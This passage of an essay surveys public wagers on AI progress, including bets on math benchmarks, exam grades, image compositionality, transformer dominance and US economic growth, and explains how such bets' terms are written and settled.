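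A critic on the forum objected that these odds did not contradict the original post, because someone who saw a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years had no reason to think the milestones more than 75% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He was baffled that someone could expect AGI soon but not a robot that washes dishes. The original poster answered that this was quite possible, because driving and handling objects require skills that writing software does not.

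Barnett also wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He and Tamay Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. A loss was therefore weak evidence against Barnett's beliefs. The 2026 bet was a better test because, at even odds, it was worth taking only if he thought he would probably win.

Barnett soon lost confidence in that bet. Within months, a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier models had, and he read through the problems for the first time. He had relied on other people, including the benchmark's creators, who described it as difficult, but many of the problems were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software. The previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. One of his critics thought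 he should also shorten his AI timeline and offered a second bet, with something else in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he had been too careless the first time.

On March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett conceded both bets and arranged to pay. He thought he had not lost yet but very likely would. Besiroglu did not concede until December 23. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, and the Olympiad gold followed in July 2025. Those two milestones were enough to lose both bets, even without a ruling on the other benchmarks. The dishwashing and driving milestones had still not been met three years after the offer.

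Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes Barnett's two reasons for the loss. His timelines had been too long, and he had not noticed that, on existing trends, he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. The second error would have been fairly easy to avoid, because the trends were public. Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken the offer, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that it was generous. One reader suggested that people with short timelines might not believe in them as much as they said. Barnett thought it more likely that they had not looked closely at the benchmarks either.

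One person on the forum argued that, having lost so early, Barnett should accept the original claim that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. The seven milestones had been about what AI could do, and he thought its effects on the world might come much later. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second date was still as late as 2047 because he allowed for regulation, wars and other delays. He had written in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) that he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039 without such delays.

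### An economist's exams

In January 2023 Barnett made another bet, this time expecting faster progress than his opponent, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it had earned a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of the promises made for them, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

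Barnett and Caplan bet $500 each, and Barnett paid his share at the start. By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, taking each exam only once. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one.

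Less than three months later, a reader ran the same exam through GPT-4, and Caplan graded it. It scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam in 2029 had an independent 50% chance of an A, an AI would get at least five As on six exams only about 11% of the time, so Caplan was right to take the bet given his own expectations.

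"Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Caplan had first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about the D, which contained the suggested answers. Friends who knew the field told him it did not. To make sure, he tried an exam from a new course with no earlier exams. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. This was a good check because GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers to an unpublished exam.

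The marks on individual questions make the first A weaker evidence of reasoning. GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what a particular author had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on the effect of licensing car mechanics, where it misapplied basic supply and demand, and 4 out of 10 on a question about credit markets and education. Some readers also complained that Caplan's marking of the second exam rewarded agreement with his politics. A student or a language model can do well on such exams by knowing the course texts and the professor's opinions. Another reader had objected to the bet from the start because passing exams has little to do with the skills people need at work.

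In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the first exam himself and also gave GPT-4 an A, though not by a huge margin. He was not yet sure that GPT-4 could get an A on five out of six exams, but AI had nearly six years to improve.

In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan said he would probably lose his bet against Barnett and was hoping to get lucky. He had won all 23 of his earlier bets that had come due, "almost always betting against drama". In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020), which was still open in October 2024. In early 2025 traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of beating Barnett.

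Caplan changed his mind about GPT-4 but only partly about its economic effects. He now expected them to be bigger and to come sooner, but he had been expecting almost none, so they could be ten times as large as he had thought and still not be huge. His rule of betting against exciting claims had worked 23 times because most such claims are exaggerated. The rule fails whenever a technology does what was claimed for it, and it gives no way to tell in advance when that will happen.

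### Papers for the *Annals of Mathematics*

Besiroglu also changed sides. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked the grander predictions about AI in a thread on X. Besiroglu replied that progress would be faster than Litt thought and proposed a bet.

Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce, on its own, number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would judge their quality. Besiroglu's statement of the bet, which appears in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, adds that the computing for each paper may cost no more than $100,000. At these stakes, Besiroglu would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he could have had good reason to bet even if he thought he would probably lose. Litt thought it quite likely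 that AI would help with such a paper by 2030, but quite unlikely that it would write one alone.

He conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months later. OpenAI had just announced that its new model, Astra, had produced ten significant results on long-standing problems. That May, an OpenAI system had also solved the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #169*, called it the first truly impressive mathematical result from an AI.

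Litt told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that the condition of the bet had not been met, but that he expected it to be met very soon. He said he had wrongly expected progress to be slower and AI to do mathematics more as people do. In 2025 the models already knew more than any mathematician. A person who knew that much would almost certainly be doing excellent research, and the models were not, so Litt concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could make up for lacking them with their superhuman strengths.

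He had also assumed that an AI capable of writing one *Annals* paper could write any of them. "That is definitely not true," he said in August. Models still did only a small part of mathematicians' work well. He had used *Annals*-level quality as a proxy for general mathematical ability, but AI was approaching that level in some kinds of work and was still well below it in others.

Litt conceded more than three years early because of a forecast, as Barnett had done. His concession is therefore evidence that a specialist had come to expect an AI to write such a paper, not that an AI had already written one.

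Litt is also the judge of a 2025 bet between Michael Druggan and another X user, who staked $1,000 each. Druggan wins if Litt says on December 31, 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. Druggan looks very likely to win, because Litt described OpenAI's ten results in an interview as solutions to pretty interesting open questions.

### Why the doubters' losses are weaker evidence than they look

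If the odds in the three conceded bets had been fair and the results independent, the side expecting faster progress would have had a 1.5% chance of winning all three (0.12 × 0.5 × 0.25). Its chance of winning the Olympiad bet would have been between 8% and 16%, taken here as 12%. The even-odds bet on seven milestones implied a 50% chance, and Litt's bet implied 25%.

The three bets were not independent. The Olympiad gold decided the first and was one of the two milestones that confirmed Barnett's loss in the second, and all three depended heavily on how fast language models improved at mathematics. If a single cause lay behind all three results, the chance of getting them all could have been as high as 12%, the chance of the least likely one. The bets also involved few people. Barnett and Besiroglu lost the 2022 bet, then changed their minds, perhaps because of it, and bet against people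 who expected slower progress than they now did.

Counting only the bets settled so far also favours the optimists. A bet that AI will do something by 2030 can end in 2026 if AI does it, or if the doubter sees it coming and concedes. The optimist normally loses only when the deadline arrives. So even if both sides were equally good forecasters, the first bets to finish would include more losses by doubters. Of these bets, only the Olympiad one ran until its deadline was close. A fair count would have to wait until every bet made in the same years had come due.

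By their own accounts, most of the losers had judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was, or sounded, for people. Christiano overestimated how hard Olympiad problems would be for machines, Barnett trusted descriptions of MATH as difficult, and Litt thought a machine would need the same abilities as a mathematician to write a top paper. David Levy had made a similar mistake in his 1977 bet on a chess ending. These accounts are better evidence than the tally of wins because other forecasters can check for the same mistake.

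The same mistake can also make people too optimistic. Putting away dishes is easy for people, and Barnett never changed his mind about the dishwashing robot. If he and Besiroglu had made a separate bet on that milestone or on Tesla's software, with the same 2026 deadline, they would probably have won.

Many others expected too much of AI. Jessica Taylor collects predictions about AI every year and checks the ones that have come due. She found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, though she warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot. Her list is as unrepresentative as the list of famous bets, but it is skewed in the opposite direction.

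Victor Taelin, a programmer, said in 2024 that he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Taylor marks the prediction as false but does not record that anyone accepted the bet, so Taelin may not have lost any money. Her other examples are forecasts without stakes. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which she judges mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. A user of X expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but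 one of the leading models had 37.2% at that point. Another user predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

Doubters also made some correct predictions for 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor thinks AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, but not four of the tasks. Taylor's own forecast underestimated AI. She had expected it to keep failing at word puzzles that are easy for people, but reasoning models could solve them.

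None of these predictions clearly cost anyone money, so they are not quite equivalent to Litt's $750 or the $500 stakes that Barnett and Besiroglu lost. The clearest cash losses by AI optimists are still old ones, such as John McCarthy's to Levy. But these forecasts were public and had dates, and the forecasters would have lost if someone had bet against them at even odds.

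## How are the terms of an AI bet written so that it can be settled?

Gary Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The terms are ten tasks that they drew up together and published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

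At these stakes, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought AI had at least a 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, chance of succeeding, while Marcus needed only a 9% chance of winning. The two men later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In early January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

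Each man also promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the winner will decide where all $22,000 goes. The break-even point is still 91%, because Brundage risks control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000.

### The offer to Elon Musk

Four of the ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022, after Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus proposed stakes of $100,000 and five tests, which he had compiled with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. The tests required AI to understand films, understand novels, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long programs without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed three of them.

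*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa matched the $100,000 and other backers raised the total to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk did not reply.

Marcus and Brundage kept every test except the kitchen test. They left out physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They added six tasks, three of which require work good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

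The additions made a large difference. When Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance, they also gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements, the threshold in the offer to Musk, would happen before 2030. The later deadline explains part of the gap, but Musk would also have needed AI to do only three fairly ordinary tasks.

### What counts as being able to do a task?

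Most of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones had numerical thresholds. Marcus and Brundage left the assessment of their tasks to a panel of judges, whom they will choose by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A numerical threshold is simple to check, but it may be easier to meet than the bettors thought, as Barnett discovered when he read the problems in the MATH benchmark. A panel can allow for that, though neither bettor can know in advance how strict the judges will be.

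The drafters also had to choose whether a bet would depend on what AI has done or on what it could do. Christiano and Yudkowsky never settled this for their Olympiad bet, so it has two versions of the deadline. Marcus and Brundage chose what is "technically feasible" by the end of 2027, because they did not want AI to be counted as failing a task just because no company had seen a commercial reason to attempt it.

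This lets the judges settle the bet even if nobody runs a test, but it makes their job harder because they may have to estimate what a team could have built. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet instead requires a committee to hold a Turing test.

A bet on whether AI can feasibly do a task needs a limit on cost, because a company with enough money and staff might manage almost anything once. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. Besiroglu and Litt allowed $100,000 of computing for each mathematics paper. Running all ten of Marcus and Brundage's tests at the full allowance would cost about $10 million in computing, to settle a bet worth $22,000.

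The allowance also conflicts with some of the tasks. AI must write the prize-quality books and screenplays with "little or no human involvement", yet the terms allow ten weeks of someone's work. A system could write a very large number of screenplays for $1 million, and the judges would have to decide whether having a person read them and pick the best was permitted effort or too much involvement.

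A bet on general intelligence needs a rule about how many systems may share the work, because ten specialised programs could each do one task without any of them being general. Marcus and Brundage rule out "10 completely separate systems" but allow some tailoring, since people also need to study films before they can write one. They don't specify whether two or five systems would be acceptable. Marcus's forecast for 2025 was stricter and counted only tasks that a single system could do. Taylor records him adding that he wouldn't be shocked if the count were zero.

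### The ten tasks in late 2026

The terms describe tasks 1 to 4 as things that ordinary adults can do, tasks 5 and 6 as expert work, and tasks 7 to 10 as the limit of human ability.

1. *Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.* Some current models accept video, so someone could try this now. It lacks an agreed test, because the terms don't set a number of films or explain how to check that a system knew when to laugh.
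2. *Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.* This looks met. Taylor thought that AI could perhaps do it by the end of 2025, and Metaculus forecasters had already given a 99% chance that it would happen before 2030.
3. *Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.* Marcus and Brundage later specified the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*. The factual part looks close to met for a model that can look up its sources, but quality is a matter of taste.
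4. *Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.* The nearest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, though its score depended heavily on the software around it. The puzzle half may be met. Nobody has defined a test for "almost any" game.
5. *Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.* A model can check every case it cites against a database, so this part looks achievable. Persuasiveness depends on the reader, and the terms don't specify how many briefs must be free of errors.
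6. *Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language.* Length is no longer the obstacle. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecast for the end of 2026 is that AI will have even odds of completing some software jobs that would take a person years. These are jobs whose results are easy to check. For 90% reliability, the forecast falls to jobs of hours or days. Whether AI passes will therefore depend on how strictly the judges read "reliably" and "bug-free".
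7. *Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.* This depends on taste. The book doesn't have to win the prize, so the judges can't simply look up the result, as Horgan could when he bet against a Nobel Prize for string theory.
8. *Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.* The same problem arises here, and the judges would be reading a script, whereas Oscar voters can watch the finished film.
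9. *Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.* AI systems solved several long-standing mathematical problems in 2026. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would first have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. They would also have to decide how much the people who chose and guided the work had contributed, and whether the result had shifted a paradigm, which can take years to become clear.
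10. *Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.* Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that AI would do this before 2030. The test is the most exact of the ten, but it is still incomplete.

The last task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. Marcus and Brundage narrowed it after Litt objected to its setup and discussed it with Davis. The test will now use 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the system must succeed on all 20. The proofs may rely only on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on results that the system can trace back to such libraries by reading at most *N* more pages. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced.

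They called the change a softening, but a perfect score is still hard to achieve. A system that translated 95% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to translate about 99.5% correctly.

Even if the judges eventually granted all of the first six tasks, Brundage would still need two of the last four. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2025 that he cannot win unless AI produces a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, being 91% sure of at least eight would mean giving each about an 89% chance. The tasks are not independent, since better models would help with most of them, but the calculation shows how much confidence the odds required.

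One reader told Marcus and Brundage that the prize-calibre tasks demand more than AGI, since very few people can do them. The bettors agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because an AI could do most people's intellectual work and still write mediocre screenplays.

### Five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a far more specific bet in June 2022. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a written prompt. It could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it might put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Combining parts correctly into a whole is called compositionality. Alexander thought slightly better models would soon manage it. A commenter, Vitor, thought AI would first need an internal model of the world,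 and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the rules of Alexander's bet. On June 1, 2025, he and his opponent would give five prompts to the image generator that Alexander judged to be the best either of them could access. The generator would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

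In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that he had persuaded Google to run the prompts on its model Imagen, which the company had announced in May, before he made the bet. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. By Alexander's count, Imagen succeeded on three prompts. Another Google model, Parti, succeeded on two and drew a correct picture for a third on its eleventh attempt, one more than the bet allowed.

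Alexander's readers objected that Imagen's pictures were not quite right. Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI, asked ten of its workers to judge them. Nine approved of the best picture of the cat, but the ten split evenly over whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the "red" basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the bet should continue, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

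| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
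| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

When Surge AI checked in January 2024, it found that the fox had lipstick but the astronaut was not exactly holding it. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had given a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, by the end of 2023. They had to predict both how good the models would be and how strict Chen would be. Some traders on other sites were furious with him.

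On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The terms were easier to meet than they sound, because each prompt needed only one correct picture out of ten. A model that drew each scene correctly 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required.

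The terms also covered only five prompts, which had been public for three years. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his post's suggestion that AI had "mastered" compositionality. He pointed out that developers can train a model on examples resembling any well-known prompt. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row when he asked it for five new characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

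Marcus gave no evidence that OpenAI had trained on Alexander's prompts, and GPT-4o also succeeded on a similar prompt that Marcus wrote himself, about a scientist in a nightclub. The failures Marcus found on other prompts are better evidence, because they show that GPT-4o still lacked a general ability to combine parts. Alexander found the same limit when he asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, and a raven holding a key. He argued that people would also lose track of such a long prompt if they heard it only once. But a person drawing from a written prompt can reread it, and Alexander admitted that the model can too.

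### Is attention all you need?

Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech made a bet about transformers without defining its main term, "Transformer-like model". Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. They use attention, which compares each word in a text with the others to determine which ones matter. The proposition, as quoted on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush that it won't.

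In an October 2022 podcast episode, Rush explained his side of the bet to Potts (2022). He was interested in S4, a state space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. He hoped that a small laboratory could still invent a replacement for the transformer. But he expected to lose, because training a very large model takes years of planning and companies would avoid risky design changes. He called it a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. A win for Frankle would therefore not show that transformers are the best possible design.

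Potts asked whether a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps, would count as something new. Many diffusion models contain transformer parts. Rush replied, "We'd have to figure it out," and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Traders on Manifold had a similar question about mixture-of-experts models, which have many specialised sub-networks and send each word to only a few of them. One trader complained that the bet's website had no details. Another had asked Rush, who reportedly said that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are transformers.

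People who later wrote similar questions tried to settle these cases in advance. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* does not count a mixture of experts as a new design, but it can count a diffusion language model or "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components". In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the transformer side wins if the result is too close to call, because no rival has clearly overtaken the transformer.

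Hybrid models have become the most important case. They combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) notes that they can outperform pure transformers. Some of the newest large models are hybrids. *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) describes the designs of published models up to November 23, 2026. A successor to the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use a linear form of attention that takes less compute and 24 use a form closer to the transformer's. One NVIDIA model has 40 layers of Mamba-2, a descendant of S4, and eight attention layers. But many others, including a new trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, still use attention throughout.

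Specialists disagree about which models count as transformers. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka writes that he could have grouped two earlier models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, with the hybrids of transformers and state space models, and he presents his classification as a personal choice. The Kimi K3 successor would probably count as a new design under the Manifold definition that includes fusions, but Frankle could reasonably call it "Transformer-like" because it keeps attention layers and the transformer's overall structure.

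With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks likely to win. In June, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) still called the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave a 98% chance that transformers would lead on the bet's end date. Manifold's traders gave only 64% in April 2026, though some of their doubt may have been about the wording. Rush's best remaining argument is that a model whose layers mostly use something other than attention is no longer a transformer. Even then, he would need such a model to lead on most benchmarks, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their designs secret.

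### Precise terms and apt ones

Alexander and Vitor's terms were precise enough to produce a clear winner in 2025, but they covered only a small part of Vitor's claim. He could pay the $100 and still maintain that image generators lack a model of the world. Marcus and Brundage's tasks are much closer to what people mean by general intelligence, so the judges will have to interpret words like "engaging" and "Pulitzer-calibre". Frankle and Rush asked the question they cared about in one sentence, which worked as long as every leading model was plainly a transformer.

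Precise terms did not prevent disputes over Alexander's bet. He had specified the number of pictures, the date and the judge, but people still argued about whether a globe counted as a bell. He had also tested the models himself and wanted them to pass. Gwern had no stake in the result, and by June 2025 the pictures were so good that it hardly mattered how strict the judge was.

Drafters can avoid some of this conflict by setting the procedure in advance and choosing the test items later. Caplan must use his six most recent exams when he settles his bet with Barnett, so no developer can train a model on them years in advance. Marcus and Brundage's revised mathematics task works the same way if the judges choose the 20 papers at the end. Alexander and Vitor could have asked a third person to write new prompts of similar difficulty on the day of the test.

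Marcus has since offered Alexander a bet that could take this form. He found half a dozen failures of GPT-4o in less than an hour, all obvious even to a teenager, and predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. To settle the bet, the two could give someone an hour with the best image generator available then and let a teenager count the mistakes. They would only have to agree beforehand on how many mistakes would count as "easy to find".

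## What do bets on growth, jobs and revenue test that milestone bets do not?

Some bettors have avoided arguments over test items and judges by betting on official economic statistics. The writer Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will change life very much, proposed such a bet in February 2026. Kling quotes his reasoning in *AI and the Economy*. Economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", deBoer argues, while vague ones like AGI let people change the criteria later. Government agencies publish figures for output, jobs and prices whether or not anyone has bet on them. A company can train a model on five well-known prompts, but the model can raise the growth rate of the United States only if it helps people produce more.

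Economic bets also suit people who disagree more about AI's effects than about its abilities. Matthew Barnett, for example, expected AI to excel at college exams about two decades before it transformed human life. Scott Alexander also forecasts ability and effect separately in *My AI Opinions*, giving a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the wait between that point and AI doing half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 50% chance that it will last less than ten years. He estimates that personal computers became invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most workers had one. Regulation could make the gap longer for AI, but a capable AI could shorten it by doing the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire.

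A bet on a milestone can end as soon as AI has the required ability. A bet on growth or jobs also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and what regulators allow, and recessions and government policy affect the same figures. The loser may therefore be right to blame something other than AI.

### Growth of 15% in a year

The largest of these bets began on August 14, 2026, when the economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms, which five people had agreed to by August 16. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it will not. The first three stake $60,000 in total and the other two $240,000,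 which implies a 20% probability (60,000/300,000) of growth that fast.

The agreement consists of three separate bets, each at 4:1. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. Ho therefore risks $200,000 to win $50,000.

Output per person doubles in 35 years if it grows at 2% a year, roughly the usual rate in the United States, and in five years if it grows at 15%. US output last grew that fast during the Second World War, when it rose by 18.9% in 1942. Moll and Ho would win even if AI raised growth to a very high 8% a year, so they don't have to believe that AI is useless.

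Economists disagree about whether AI could produce an explosion of this kind. Princeton University's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a set of webinar slides, outlines two possibilities. AI may reinforce its own progress, or "weak links" may hold growth back. If making a product takes ten equally long steps, one after another, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, output can rise at most tenfold, because the tenth step takes as long as before. If AI speeds up only five of the steps, output can at most double. According to the slides, the two possibilities will be hard to tell apart for many years. If Moll wins, it may be because the weak links are permanent, or because 2033 was too early for AI to overcome them.

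Several clauses deal with ways the official figure could mislead, including one that covers recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6% without anyone being richer than before the slump. Commenters on *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a forum post, had already raised this problem with a proposed bet on 10% growth. Moll's terms compare each quarter with the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so this rebound would count as no growth. The clause also makes the bet harder for MacAskill's side to win after a slump. If AI lifted output from 85 to 110 in a year, output would have grown by 29%, but the bet would count only the 10% rise above the old peak.

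Another clause, which MacAskill posted, requires the population figure to include only human beings. If statisticians counted AI systems as part of the population, and there were as many of them as people, measured GDP per person would halve, even during a boom.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the GDP figures, publishes several estimates for each quarter and keeps revising them. MacAskill's side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, except that if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions cannot reopen the bet, so a first estimate of 15.6% would settle it even if the bureau then lowered the figure to 14%. This rule sacrifices some accuracy to give the bet a definite end. In James Annan's bet on record temperatures, the revised figures that favoured him came too late. If the bureau stops publishing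 the series, a neutral arbiter will decide.

The bettors adjust the stakes for inflation but have not deposited them with a third party. Moll calls the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". The bettors therefore don't have to lock up $300,000 for more than seven years. If the stock market returned 7% a year, Ho's $200,000 would grow by about $130,000 in that time, far more than the $50,000 he can win. But the winners must trust the losers to pay. A payment may also matter less to MacAskill's side if the country has suddenly become much richer. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

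Alex Tabarrok, the economist who hears appeals in Bryan Caplan's bet on exams, thinks both sides believe their positions. He writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that he would side with Moll.

### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

DeBoer's offer covers much more than growth. He proposed to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029, which he defined with 17 conditions that must all hold for him to win. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* lets traders bet play money on each condition separately.

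| Condition | Chance on April 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026 | 86% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% in total | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
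| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
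| The median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| College graduates earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |
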